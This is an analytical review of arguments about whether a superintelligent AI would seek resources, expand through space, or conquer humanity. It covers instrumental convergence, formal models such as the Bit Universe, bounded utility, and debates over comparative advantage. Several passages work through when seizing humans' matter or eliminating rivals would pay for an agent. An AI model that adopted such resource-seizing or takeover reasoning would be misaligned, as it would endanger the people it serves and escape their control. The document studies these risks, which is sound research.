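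His standard example is a robot that wants only to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot would play better with more computing power, and with money for books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) extends the argument to space, where most resources are and where whoever arrives first can use them longer and keep others away. If somebody already holds the resources, a system will be motivated to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

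That list includes both trade and murder because the robot's goal gives it no reason to prefer one to the other, apart from the resources each would take. Omohundro also describes a "resource balance principle", by which a rational system divides its resources so that one more unit would do equal good wherever it was used. Applied to expansion, this suggests that an agent would start taking organised matter before it had used up all the unorganised matter. As the easily gathered unorganised matter nearby ran out, the easiest conquests would become more worthwhile than reaching the most distant galaxies.

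In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave this reasoning the form most philosophers now discuss, by combining two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which is a general version of taking values as given. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals, which an agent wants because they help it reach something else, are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Resource acquisition is one of his examples.

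Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to infer that a superintelligence without a social world would acquire only the resources it needs to run its own mind, even though people seek wealth partly for status, mates and influence. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose, including faster or longer thinking, extra minds, backups and defences. They also become easier to obtain. Once a civilisation can build a self-reproducing probe, it can settle a large part of the observable universe with one successful launch, so expansion is worthwhile even if the extra resources are worth very little.

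His most striking case is an agent that cares only about one small volume of space, such as the surface of its home planet. It still has reason to harvest the stars, both to calculate better ways of arranging that volume and to build thicker defences around it. Bostrom makes a similar point about an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, provided it could do so without sacrificing anything it cared about.

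Bostrom also considers an agent that discounts the future. Suppose a launch at time t costs c and brings a benefit b after a flight of length d, and the agent discounts at a rate r. The launch is worth

e^(−rt) × (b·e^(−rd) − c)

today. The launch date t only scales the whole expression and cannot turn a gain into a loss, so if a probe is worth sending now, a similar one will be worth sending in a hundred million years. The length of the flight is another matter. At 1% a year, even a star worth 10³⁰ times the cost of reaching it does not justify a flight of more than about 6,900 years. An impatient agent would therefore keep hopping between neighbouring stars but would never launch straight at Andromeda.

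The idea that one launch, using few resources, could be enough to settle the reachable universe supports expansion much more than conquest. Bostrom assumes that this region contains no other intelligent life. If it does, each inhabited system may require a separate war that uses further resources, and one probe is no longer enough. He grants that a late-starting agent may find nothing left to settle, and adds that an agent unsure whether it has powerful rivals faces strategic complications "that we do not currently fully comprehend". He has fewer doubts about the planet where the superintelligence begins, writing in a footnote that human beings might be threats to such an agent and "certainly constitute physical resources".

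The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if some things would help with a wide range of goals, it does not follow that a wide range of agents will pursue them, or will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In the formula, these scruples raise either the present value of what others hold or the cost of taking it. His objection is therefore compatible with the formula, but it challenges the assumption that the other terms will be small. Bostrom's and Omohundro's arguments do rely on this assumption. Omohundro's robot, for example, robs the bank because its designers gave it no goal other than chess.

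### The model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares

These arguments were informal until Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned them into theorems in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Their model divides the universe into n regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and each region's next state depends only on its present state and the action taken there. The agent also divides a stock of resources among the regions. The resources assigned to a region determine which actions the agent can take there, and those actions may use up resources or produce new ones. Resources can include technology, or whatever the agent needs to reach a distant region.

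When the agent stops, it receives a score

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent picks whichever feasible strategy gives the highest score. It is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region in which every action gives back the resources it used and at least one action yields something new.

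The central theorem concerns a region i to which the agent is indifferent. Let u be the best score the agent can reach in all the other regions without drawing anything from region i. If a cheap lunch in region i would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere that scores more than u, then every optimal strategy takes new resources from region i. This is because a strategy that takes nothing from region i can score at most u elsewhere, and region i adds the same constant either way, so the strategy that draws on it scores higher.

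A further theorem relaxes the assumption that the agent is indifferent to the state of region i. Let Δ be the largest difference that this state could make to the agent's score. The result still holds if the plan elsewhere scores more than u + Δ. For instance, if u is 1,000 and Δ is 10, the agent will draw on the region for any plan that scores above 1,010. This applies the gain formula's comparison to a whole region, with Δ as the most the agent could lose by spoiling what is there.

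Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that rational agents will tend to "seize all available resources", but their theorems guarantee only that the agent takes something from the region, and one solar panel in a desert would count. For a stronger result they turn to a toy model, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits that are 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which leaves an X and yields one unit of energy, or it can spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible and gives each region its own weight.

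Suppose a toy universe has two regions of four bits each. Region A reads 0000, and region H, where people live, reads 0110. An agent cares only about A. If it leaves H alone, it must burn two bits of A to flip the other two, and it scores 2. If it burns all of H, it can flip every bit of A, and it scores 4. H's bits give the same energy whether people carefully arranged them or nobody ever touched them, so Bostrom's "no difference" is exactly true in this toy universe.

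Caring about H would not make the agent protect the inhabitants' pattern either. If the agent gives H any positive weight, an optimal strategy leaves at most one 0 in H and turns the other bits into 1s or burns them, so the inhabitants keep what they want only if they want a row of 1s.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who held that resources are so abundant that powerful machines will leave humanity alone. They reply that an agent can use Earth's resources as well as those elsewhere, so anyone who expects it to spare the Earth must show that stripping the biosphere would take more resources than it yields. They cite Freitas's figures that each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight per day and holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living things. Burning the biosphere would therefore yield about as much energy as ten days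 of sunlight, so using the land for solar collectors would bring a more lasting gain.

The reply is sound if the agent meets no resistance, and in the model it meets none. Events in one region cannot directly change the state of another, so people in H cannot strike back at A. The definition of a cheap lunch, read strictly, also excludes an attack that permanently uses up fuel, even if the attack captures far more than it burns. The theorems therefore cover conquest only when it causes the agent no lasting loss, which is the case where the conclusion was least in doubt. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is in effect omniscient and outside the world it acts on. They also say that the model can include other agents only if the first agent can predict their responses.

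The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks that such specific assumptions about the environment give limited support to a claim about "a wide range of situations". In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses ordinary decision trees instead. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. He proves that if a richer position extends that set in every direction, any agent that maximises expected utility and is not indifferent between all outcomes will prefer it, and will accept some small risk to get it. Money, energy and computing power come close to having this effect. But Tarsney concedes that real choices can rarely be ranked this way, since most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Thorstad reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow suspects taking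 over the world would also close off some possibilities, because it would leave fewer other agents to interact with.

When neither of two positions gives an agent more power in every respect, its choice between them depends on its goals. Imagine ten possible outcomes and two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to one in four, leaving the others at one in twelve each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, while an agent that only wants to achieve one outcome prefers the second. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict every such choice without some knowledge of the agent's goals. We have that knowledge about Bostrom's maximiser. If it values each further star as much as the last, every future confined to one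 solar system ranks near the bottom of its scale, and it should accept considerable risk for a chance at the other stars. Tarsney likewise expects the prediction that agents will seek power to work best for those with a good chance of near-absolute power.

He leaves open when seeking power means taking it from someone else. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept any suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings and nobody loses by it. Two maximisers could share the universe in this way only if one structure satisfied both, because an atom used in one arrangement is not available for a different one.

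## The case that a superintelligence would have no need to expand

EvMick assumed that someone who has enough will stop wanting more. Bostrom's maximiser by definition never has enough, so Bostrom's argument leaves open how other kinds of agent would behave. Astronomers had already taken a position similar to EvMick's about alien civilisations in the 1970s and 1980s, and philosophers have since defended a version about goals.

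### Civilisations that gave up growth

In 1975 Michael Hart argued that if other technological civilisations existed, their colonists would have reached Earth by now. He doubted that a loss of motivation could explain their absence, because it would have to affect every civilisation in the Galaxy. Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, replied that population growth does affect them all, because it outruns territory whatever the local biology. They drew the opposite conclusion from the Malthusian argument, which treats this growth as a reason to expect expansion. They held that expansion could never relieve overcrowding for long, so any society that lasts must learn to keep its numbers almost constant. Such a society no longer needs other worlds to house its people.

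They also calculated how slowly such a society would spread if it did send out colonists. In their model, one person in a hundred million leaves for another star system each year, the populations of settled worlds grow by 0.01% a year, and only worlds near the edge of the territory send settlers. The edge advances three or four light-years every million years. Colonists from the nearest independent civilisation could have reached Earth only if that civilisation had lasted more than 30 million years, or 13 billion years if its population did not grow. These figures assume ships that carry whole communities. The replicators that Armstrong and Sandberg describe need no emigrants, so a superintelligence could spread much faster if it wanted to.

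The argument about motive doesn't depend on these figures. Its weakness is that, although growth must slow eventually, a civilisation could settle a great many stars first. Nielsen (2017), in *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel*, imagines civilisations that stop growing only when they reach the limit of what a galaxy can support. They would become as static as Newman and Sagan expect, but only after expanding.

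Newman and Sagan also expected restraint because an advanced society might abolish ageing. Interstellar flight is presumably more dangerous than staying at home. If people inherit their attitude to danger, those who most want to go on living would outlast the adventurous over time. The result might be a civilisation with "a profound commitment to stasis". This argument applies to travellers who can die on the way, but a superintelligence that stays at home and sends a probe risks only the probe.

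Their later argument, that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves, counts against conquest more than against expansion, because a peaceful civilisation could still settle empty worlds. The argument also assumes that several powers hold the weapons at once. If one superintelligence disarmed its rivals before they could strike back, its aggression would help it survive.

In *The Evolution of Technological Civilizations*, Papagiannis (1988) considered it unrealistic to carry resources between stars, and concluded that civilisations could last for millions of years only with practically zero growth in their use of matter and energy. But settlers can use resources where they find them, and a maximiser that values a structure equally everywhere can build it around distant stars.

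Other astronomers thought that advanced civilisations would satisfy their curiosity by radio. *Exponential Expansion* (1985) describes a dispute between them and people who believed that something drives us inexorably to colonise space. Nielsen finds it odd to imagine a civilisation patient enough to wait tens of thousands of years for a reply but unwilling to send a ship that takes as long.

All these writers reasoned from the needs of living things, and a superintelligence might have different ones. A post on Centauri Dreams (2008) complains that enthusiasts for a posthuman future usually expect it to pursue "the same old, biological, Darwinian aims" by new means. Sebastian (2026), in *Against Grabby Expansion*, a self-published paper developed in dialogue with a language model, goes further and treats the expectation of expansion as a projection of modern industrial economics. In the paper's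 simulation, settled populations outlast expanding ones, but Sebastian concedes that this is not independent evidence, because the simulation assumes the paper's own claim that expansion is a ruinous drain on resources. If people did project their own economy onto other minds, that would be a reason to doubt their forecast, but it would not show that a superintelligence will be content with little, which depends on its goals.

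### How much is enough

A satiable goal is one that an agent can fully or almost fully meet with limited resources. A bounded utility function is a convenient way to describe it. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected number. If the function is bounded, the number can never pass a certain maximum. One example is

U(r) = 1 − e^(−r/k)

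where r is the amount of resources the agent can use and k is a constant that sets how much it needs. The maximum is 1, and an agent with r has e^(−r/k) still to gain.

| Resources held | Utility | Still to gain |
|---|---|---|
| k | 0.63 | 37% |
| 3k | 0.95 | 5% |
| 5k | 0.993 | 0.7% |
| 10k | 0.99995 | 1 part in 22,000 |
| 20k | 0.999999998 | 1 part in 485 million |

Such an agent is technically a maximiser, because it always prefers more, even though its goal is satiable. It would accept an extra galaxy if offered one, but it has very little reason to risk anything to get it.

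Suppose an attempt to expand would bring practically unlimited resources if it succeeded, and would lose the agent everything it has if it failed. With a probability p of failure, trying is worth about 1 − p and staying at home is worth 1 − e^(−r/k). The agent should try only if p is below e^(−r/k), so it stops once it holds

r = k × ln(1/p)

The agent stops at about 7k if the risk is one in a thousand, about 14k if it is one in a million, and about 21k if it is one in a billion. Making expansion a thousand times safer therefore leads the agent to want only about another 7k.

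Having to spend resources won't stop an agent from expanding if it is sure to get back more than it spends, however small the gain. It will stop only if expanding puts what it already has at risk or means losing something else it cares about. For example, if leaving its neighbours undisturbed is worth a millionth of its total utility, it will stop at 14k even when it is certain to win.

Diminishing returns, which people sometimes cite instead, mean that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. They are not enough to remove the reason to expand on the scale of the reachable universe. The table below gives the highest risk of losing everything that each of four agents would accept for the chance to multiply its holdings by 10²⁰, with k set to 1. A factor of 10²⁰ is roughly the step from one star to all the stars in Bostrom's higher estimate.

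| Utility of r units | Agent that holds 10 | Agent that holds 100 |
|---|---|---|
| r | all but 1 chance in 10²⁰ | the same |
| √r | all but 1 chance in 10 billion | the same |
| r/(r + 1) | 9% | 1% |
| 1 − e^(−r) | 0.005% | about 4 in 10⁴⁴ |

The square-root agent has diminishing returns, and in the previous section it turned down a 60% chance of doubling its holdings. Yet it would accept almost certain ruin for a chance at a prize this large. Only the two bounded functions make the agent cautious, and with the one that approaches its maximum slowly, it would still take a 9% risk.

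Even a rapidly satiated agent may still want a lot of resources, depending on k. If k is the output of one power station, the agent could be content with a small part of the Earth. If k is a galaxy, it will want about ten galaxies, and humans will find it hard to distinguish from a maximiser with no limit.

### Goals limited in time or place

As Bostrom showed, an agent that discounts the future may still keep expanding. But discounting greatly reduces what it stands to gain. Settlers who move outwards at nearly light speed take a shell of 4πt² cubic light-years in year t. If the agent discounts at a rate δ, all those shells together are worth as much to it as 8π/δ³ cubic light-years received today, which is a sphere with a radius of about 1.8/δ. At 1% a year, that radius is 182 light-years, so the agent would value an endless expansion no more than getting everything within that distance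 at once. It would still launch probes, but it should refuse large risks that a patient agent would take.

A goal can also be limited in space. The online essay *Cosmic expansion and AI motivation* points out that the orthogonality thesis allows goals that count against expansion. A superintelligence might value unspoiled nature, or want to keep its activities within the solar system or use fewer resources. According to the essay, nobody knows how likely such goals are, but developers would plausibly include some of them.

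An agent that cares only about the solar system may still collect distant resources to improve or defend it, as Bostrom argued. But it must bring home whatever it gains, so Papagiannis's point about transport applies more strongly to it than to a maximiser that can build anywhere. It can send home the results of a calculation as a signal, but it cannot usefully transport most of a distant star's energy, so its reason to harvest stars weakens with distance. By contrast, an agent that wants not to act beyond the solar system has a direct reason to stay, however useful the stars might be.

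Developers would have to specify such a limit carefully. A reader commenting on the essay observed that a system which literally selects the actions that maximise a function will not interpret that function with common sense, even if it has common sense. If its developers assume it will know when to stop and leave the limit out of its goal, it won't stop just because it understands what they meant.

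### Whether a goal implies acquiring resources

Omohundro and Bostrom meant their arguments about resources to cover a very wide range of goals, including many that sound limited. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin denies that the arguments succeed in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He accepts that an agent has a reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals, but he rejects Bostrom's claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. His objection depends on what "promotes" means.

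Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some specific alternative. Promoting a goal naturally means making it more likely to be achieved, so the action has to be compared with something. Comparing it with doing nothing doesn't always work. Sharadin imagines a job applicant who will get the job by doing nothing and lose it by doing anything else. Doing nothing clearly promotes the applicant's goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin also rejects two other baselines.

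Sharadin illustrates the consequence with a man called Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. This is alarming only if Brett has to choose between those two meals. Similarly, acquiring extreme resources rather than none would help with almost any goal, but a superintelligence would rarely face that choice. Sharadin suggests that people could prevent the choice from arising by giving every agent a basic income.

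Sharadin thinks it is false that extreme resources promote almost any goal better than moderate ones do, which is the claim that would imply danger. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class is less likely to succeed with extreme wealth.

Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal by making the world match the goal's content more closely. If an agent wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, counting each grain promotes its goal, but acquiring another planet doesn't, because the goal doesn't involve planets. On its own, this account seems too strict, because it would give the gum buyer no reason to fetch a dollar from home when the goal is to buy gum, not to have money. Its defenders usually combine it with the idea that an action promotes a goal by making success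 more probable, so we must again compare extreme and moderate amounts of resources.

Some goals are open-ended, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, and more resources seem to help with these without limit. Sharadin replies that Bostrom has not shown that most possible goals are like this, and that Gallow has given reasons to doubt it. Sharadin also argues that having resources is different from pursuing them. He would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones, and it can fail more disastrously.

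The gum example relies on the two chances of success being exactly equal. By Sharadin's definition, any increase in probability counts as promotion, and a million dollars would help if the shop had suddenly raised its price or the owner needed persuading to open. Extra resources would also help Bostrom's agent that rechecks its 32 paperclips, provided, as he stipulates, that acquiring them has no relevant downside. An agent with an easy goal should therefore acquire more resources if the extra chance of success outweighs the risk of pursuing them. In the bounded example, this means comparing e^(−r/k) with p.

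Sharadin also argues, in a companion paper, that any such reason would probably be very weak. This seems a better objection than denying that the reason exists. It fits Tarsney's result that an agent will accept some small risk for a richer position, because an agent that already holds 20k would accept only a risk below one in 485 million. It also supports Thorstad's doubt about how far agents would go, because an agent with a satiable goal may stop long before it disempowers humanity.

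None of this refutes Bostrom's 1997 message, which was about an agent that already wanted as much matter as possible. Sharadin's distinction between having and pursuing also applies to that agent, since a maximiser should refuse an attempt to get more matter if it will probably end up with less. But because the agent could gain the reachable universe, it would refuse very few attempts for that reason.

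### Why an agent with enough might still expand

An agent that has almost everything it wants may still worry about losing it. A superintelligence that wants only 32 paperclips and has them could have miscounted, or an asteroid could destroy them. Extra resources can reduce both dangers, which exist even without a competitor.

Checking for errors and keeping backups don't necessarily require much expansion. Suppose each check of the paperclips misses an error one time in a hundred, independently of the others. The chance that five checks all miss it is one in ten billion. Backups work the same way. If each site has a 10% chance of destruction and the disasters are independent, the chance of losing all ten sites is also one in ten billion. An agent concerned only with accidents might settle a few star systems and leave billions of others unsettled.

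Competitors change this result, because an attack can hit every site. A rival that expands without limit could eventually surround any small territory, however many backups it contains. A satiable agent that expects such a rival might try to stop it early, or take far more matter than it wants to use in order to keep it from the rival. Fear could thus lead a satiable agent to behave much like a maximiser, with a reason to conquer as well as expand.

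Even without rivals, an agent that needs little energy each year could want a great deal in total if it wants to continue for as long as possible. If it needs a millionth of the Sun's output and can store the rest perfectly, a Sun-like star that shines for ten billion years will supply it for 10¹⁶ years. With 10²⁰ such stars, it could last for 10³⁶ years. Its needs in any one year can be fully met, but its goal is still as open-ended as calculating the digits of pi. The agent would be content with a limited territory only if it also had a limit on how long it wanted to last, or discounted the distant future.

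A superintelligence might also have several goals, and one unbounded goal among them could be enough to make it expand. Suppose it uses a units of resources for a satiable goal and b units for an open-ended one, and its total utility is

U = 1 − e^(−a/k) + w × b/k

where w is the small weight it gives to the open-ended goal. If w is one trillionth, the agent puts about the first 28k into the satiable goal, because that is where each unit does most good. Everything after that goes to the open-ended goal. With 10²⁰k within reach, the open-ended part would be worth a hundred million, compared with a maximum of 1 for the satiable part. The agent would risk everything it had for slightly better than one chance in a hundred million of getting it all.

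This reply does not depend on competition, but it assumes that nothing cancels the open-ended goal. If the agent also dislikes using resources, and this dislike grows with each unit and has a weight of two trillionths, it will stop after about 27k units. The designers could also bound the agent's total utility rather than only some of its goals. If they bound goals individually and miss one that nothing opposes, the bounds on the others make little difference once the agent can reach the stars.

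Billy Brown made the remaining reply on the Extropians list in June 2000. He argued that even if 99.999999999% of a population voluntarily gave up replication, the replicators would come to dominate it. This would take about 37 doublings if the number of non-replicators stayed constant. Hal Finney objected that the replicators would have to keep their desire to replicate and be free of constraints. Brown answered that the argument requires only an environment in which natural selection can take place. But Finney's conditions are close to the ones that Hanson's model assumes, and the majority could stop the replicators while they are still one in a hundred billion.

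The same reply is a serious problem for Newman, Sagan and Papagiannis, because they wanted to explain the behaviour of every civilisation in the Galaxy. Nielsen notes that if only 1% of humanity took an interest in relativistic spaceflight, there would still be seventy million explorers. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that many arguments from sustainability commit a "monocultural fallacy" by assuming that all civilisations, and all groups within them, will make the same choice. It estimates that colonising the whole Galaxy would take less than a billion years, so one exception that kept expanding could fill it.

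Assuming a single culture may not be a mistake if there is only one superintelligence. If its probes copy its goals almost perfectly, restraint would not depend on agreement among billions of individuals. The astronomers' argument required every society to give up growth, but a lone superintelligence would only need goals with no unbounded part, provided that its copies and successors kept them.

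## The case that trade beats conquest

Contentment protects a superintelligence's neighbours only if its goals can be fully satisfied. Trade might also protect them from a maximiser, which always wants more but should leave a neighbour alone whenever it gains more by trading than by robbing. Carl Feynman made this objection in a message that Bostrom answered on 31 August 1997. Feynman thought that employment might likewise be more profitable than enslavement, and he saw no reason why comparative advantage should stop working between parties of vastly different power.

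Eric Watt Forste objected to Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence would scrap the other computers in the universe. Forste saw existing hardware as something to use, "not as raw feedstock atoms", because building on machines that already work usually takes far fewer resources than starting from scratch. He also argued that an agent with complex values would find it hard to calculate which arrangement of matter was best, so it would hesitate to destroy a computer in case the result was worse. In a market, it could pay for the computing it wanted, including human thought. Forste (1996), in *Thinking about the future*, had already argued that a superintelligence with many projects would find most of them easier with a civilisation's cooperation, so its other aims would outweigh any wish to destroy that civilisation.

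### What comparative advantage proves

Comparative advantage explains why it can pay to buy something from a person who is worse than you at making it. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a human and an AI both make hamburgers and cat videos, at these costs in energy:

| | One hamburger | One cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

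The AI uses less energy than the human to make either a hamburger or a video. But the AI could make four hamburgers with the energy it uses to make one video, while the human could make only one. If the human makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers, the human gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

Any price between one and four hamburgers leaves both better off. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* points out that the principle doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gain, so a strong bargainer could push the price towards one hamburger and leave the human with almost none of it. The AI doesn't gain much either. At a price of two hamburgers it saves 10 joules per video, so if explaining the order, waiting for a slow-thinking human and checking the result takes more than 10 joules, it does better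 by making the video itself. People could in principle give ants crumbs for cleaning a cafeteria floor, but nobody knows how to arrange the deal with them.

The human in this example uses 10,000 joules to make one video. If the AI seized those joules, it could make 500. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that both traders have the option of being left alone, as *Comparative Advantage and AI* explains. It proves that they can do at least as well by trading as by keeping apart. Steven Byrnes makes the same point in *Four Ways Learning Econ Makes People Dumber re: Future AI* (2025), where he writes that "killing people and taking their stuff" is sometimes the most profitable choice. The stronger party might also force the weaker one to work without pay, as *Why Comparative Advantage Does Not Help Horses* mentions.

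### Bostrom's calculation

In his reply to Feynman, Bostrom compared the benefits and drawbacks of conquest one by one. He imagined a superintelligence deciding whether to destroy a second, "budding" one that had refused a negotiated merger into a single power that would partly serve the aims of each.

- **Costs:** the attack ties up some resources for a short time. If the rival is already fairly advanced, the fighting may also do damage that takes a while to repair. The victor loses whatever it would have gained by trading with the rival.
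- **Benefits:** the victor gets the rival's half of all the resources that anyone will ever settle. It also removes the risk that the rival will one day attack, and is then safe from outside threats until it meets an advanced alien civilisation.

Bostrom thought that gaining half of all resources would alone outweigh the losses from conquest. Losing the trade would hardly matter, because the victor could use the captured resources to produce everything the rival would have produced, without having to buy it. He allowed only two plausible exceptions: a balance of terror in which war would kill both sides, and certain strong ethical motives.

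His point about lost trade is a good answer to Feynman. Comparative advantage is attractive in this debate because it means both parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. But the better party can also take the other's resources, produce everything the other would have produced, and keep what the other would have consumed. A weak neighbour is therefore safer if it has an absolute advantage in something the stronger party wants, which comparative advantage doesn't guarantee.

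Hal Finney sided with Bostrom on 3 September. He granted that free people usually work harder than slaves, which is why trade tends to beat slavery among humans. But he thought a conqueror with nanotechnology could turn captured resources into an extension of its own will. Forste replied that nobody knew whether such control was possible, or whether anyone could build a mind from scratch. He argued that minds are worth more than land in an information economy, and that a conqueror loses the minds of the conquered.

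Feynman wrote that he "utterly" disagreed, but gave no argument in that message. On 4 September Bostrom called the objection from comparative advantage "mistaken". He added that he was claiming only that it would be rational for a power without ethical motives to eliminate its rivals, not that the first such power would do so.

Suppose the stronger power gains 1 unit a year by trading with a rival, and would gain 1,000 a year by converting the rival's matter. It would then recover the resources used in a 10,000-unit war in just over ten years. Trade is better only if the war uses up more than 999 units for every year that the power expects to use the matter, and a power that plans for billions of years will rarely face a war that uses up so much. The result changes if the rival can do something that the conqueror can't. If trade brought in 1,100 units a year, seizing the matter would be a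 mistake even if the war used up nothing.

### A rival that holds one planet

Bostrom's figure of one half assumes two equal contenders, each of which would otherwise settle half of the reachable universe. If the rival instead holds one Earth-sized planet and will never grow, its share is roughly 3 × 10⁻²⁶ on Bostrom's higher estimate of the stars within reach, so the main benefit in his calculation shrinks by a factor of more than 10²⁵. The benefit of ending a threat also shrinks, provided the stronger power can be sure its neighbour will stay small.

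Losses that are negligible next to half the universe, such as those from delay, may be larger than the value of a planet. A light-speed traveller who leaves a year later loses one light-year from a maximum range of 16.6 billion, which reduces the reachable volume by a fraction of about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. For a expanding power, gaining half the universe would be worth delaying the whole expansion by more than three billion years, while gaining one planet's matter would be worth a delay of only about five billionths of a second.

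This doesn't make the planet safe, since a power could fight at home while sending out probes. If the planet has no defences, seizing it may still take fewer resources than it yields, though a slight preference for leaving it alone would save it.

Distance also favours peace. Bishop, another member of the list, argued in September 1997 that settling a new star system takes much less effort than wiping out every competitor in an occupied one, and that a colony is easier to defend than to attack. On that view, a maximiser should leave occupied systems alone until it runs short of empty ones.

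The dispute returned in 1999, when Julian Assange told the list that only religious faith could lead anyone to expect superintelligences to do anything with humanity except grind it up for spare atoms. Another member disagreed, and asked whether the law of comparative advantage supported that view. Bradbury (1999), in *SI Comparative Advantage*, explained the law and applied it to dealings among superintelligences, but didn't say what they would do with humanity. He pictured them around different stars, with different supplies of energy, metals and knowledge. Changing a star's course takes a lot of resources, so he expected them to plan far ahead and allocate the galaxy's resources by contract. But a conqueror could take over a rival's energy and metals, and of the advantages he listed, only the knowledge would be likely to be lost in a war. His forecast depends more on war over such distances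 using a lot of resources than on comparative advantage.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

A superintelligence built on Earth would start out close to its weakest neighbours, humans. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute responds to the claim that the solar system is so large that superintelligences will have no use for Earth. If they surrounded the Sun with collectors, leaving a gap for Earth's light would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sunlight they could collect. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. He argues that superintelligences could easily spare the sunlight, just as Arnault could easily afford the $77, but that this doesn't give them a reason to do so.

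Yudkowsky compares buying the sunlight to selling Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if a cookie were worth that much to Arnault, he would refuse as long as he could get one for less elsewhere. Yudkowsky accepts that trade can benefit a country that is worse at making everything. In his example of hot dogs and buns, trade saves one country an hour of labour out of 26 and the other five hours out of 50. But the example assumes that both countries go on existing. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work didn't always cover the cost of their hay.

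Earth's sunlight would be expensive to buy in full. About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts reach the planet, or some 22 megawatts for each of eight billion people. To pay for that share, each person would have to sell something that a superintelligence couldn't make for itself with 22 megawatts, enough to run more than 200,000 human bodies at 100 watts each. People could ask for less. Yudkowsky notes that 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive, and each person would then only have to produce more than a superintelligence could with 100 watts. That would be much easier, but most people would still produce less than a machine that could make a hamburger with 5 joules.

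Readers debated the essay on the forum LessWrong, where it appeared as *ASIs Will Not Leave Just a Little Sunlight for Earth*. One pointed out that a superintelligence with the whole reachable universe would give up a share some 10²⁰ times smaller than Yudkowsky's figure. But a smaller sacrifice helps only if the agent has some reason to make it, such as a little kindness. Another reader argued that energy is especially valuable at the start, because an agent with more of it can launch more probes before distant galaxies move out of reach. The effect is real but tiny, since Earth's sunlight would shorten a six-hour launch by about ten millionths of a second. That time saving is worth some 2,000 times as much as the planet's matter, but still less than one part in 10²² of the reachable universe.

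Most of the argument about trade concerned the resources that war uses up. One critic noted that workers earn far more than $77 from billionaires, and that some countries with hardly any army are not invaded. The usual explanation is that war uses up more resources than trade when the parties can compromise, and the critic complained that Yudkowsky never shows why a superintelligence would be an exception. Yudkowsky's defenders supplied two assumptions. The first was that a superintelligence would have technology, such as nanotechnology, that let it kill everyone using almost no resources. The second was that no other AI would be both worth trading with and concerned about humans. The critic doubted that killing everyone would take no resources at all. Yudkowsky later said that he had meant to refute only the argument from the size of the solar system.

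The same critic expected AIs to grow up inside an existing system of law and property, where they could get rich by making contracts. Another reader replied that the AIs would eventually produce everything, while humans lived on investments and taxes. The AIs could then all gain by agreeing to stop paying, and humans would be safe only as long as the AIs failed to agree.

Peace among humans may be a poor guide to how a superintelligence would behave. The economist Garett Jones argued that the powerful today find it better to trade with the powerless than to destroy them. In response, *AGI and War* points out that people currently account for most of the value of production, so an invader who kills them destroys most of what was worth taking. Suppose people contribute 60 of the 100 units a region produces, and land and machines contribute 40. An invader who kills everyone keeps at most 40.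 If machines can do the people's work for 1 unit, the invader keeps 99.

Thompson (2025) is more hopeful. In *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*, he uses a simple economic model to argue that, under "surprisingly weak conditions", even an acquisitive superintelligence would stop short of taking everything. If there are several superintelligences and people can flee from one to another, competition limits how badly each can treat them. A superintelligence with no rivals would have a stake in all that humanity produces, so it would behave like a ruler who taxes a country instead of looting it. A superintelligence with no long-term stake would still have a reason to trade, because people could withhold what they had yet to produce.

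A ruler who taxes people 40 units a year will, by the third year, have collected more than one who seizes 100 units once. But this comparison assumes that nothing else could use the people's resources more productively. If the ruler could replace them with machines that yield 1,000 a year, it would gain more by taking the land and would have no economic reason to keep the people. Their threat to withhold future work would fail for the same reason. Thompson's conditions are therefore most plausible early on, while a superintelligence still depends on people to run its power stations and make its chips.

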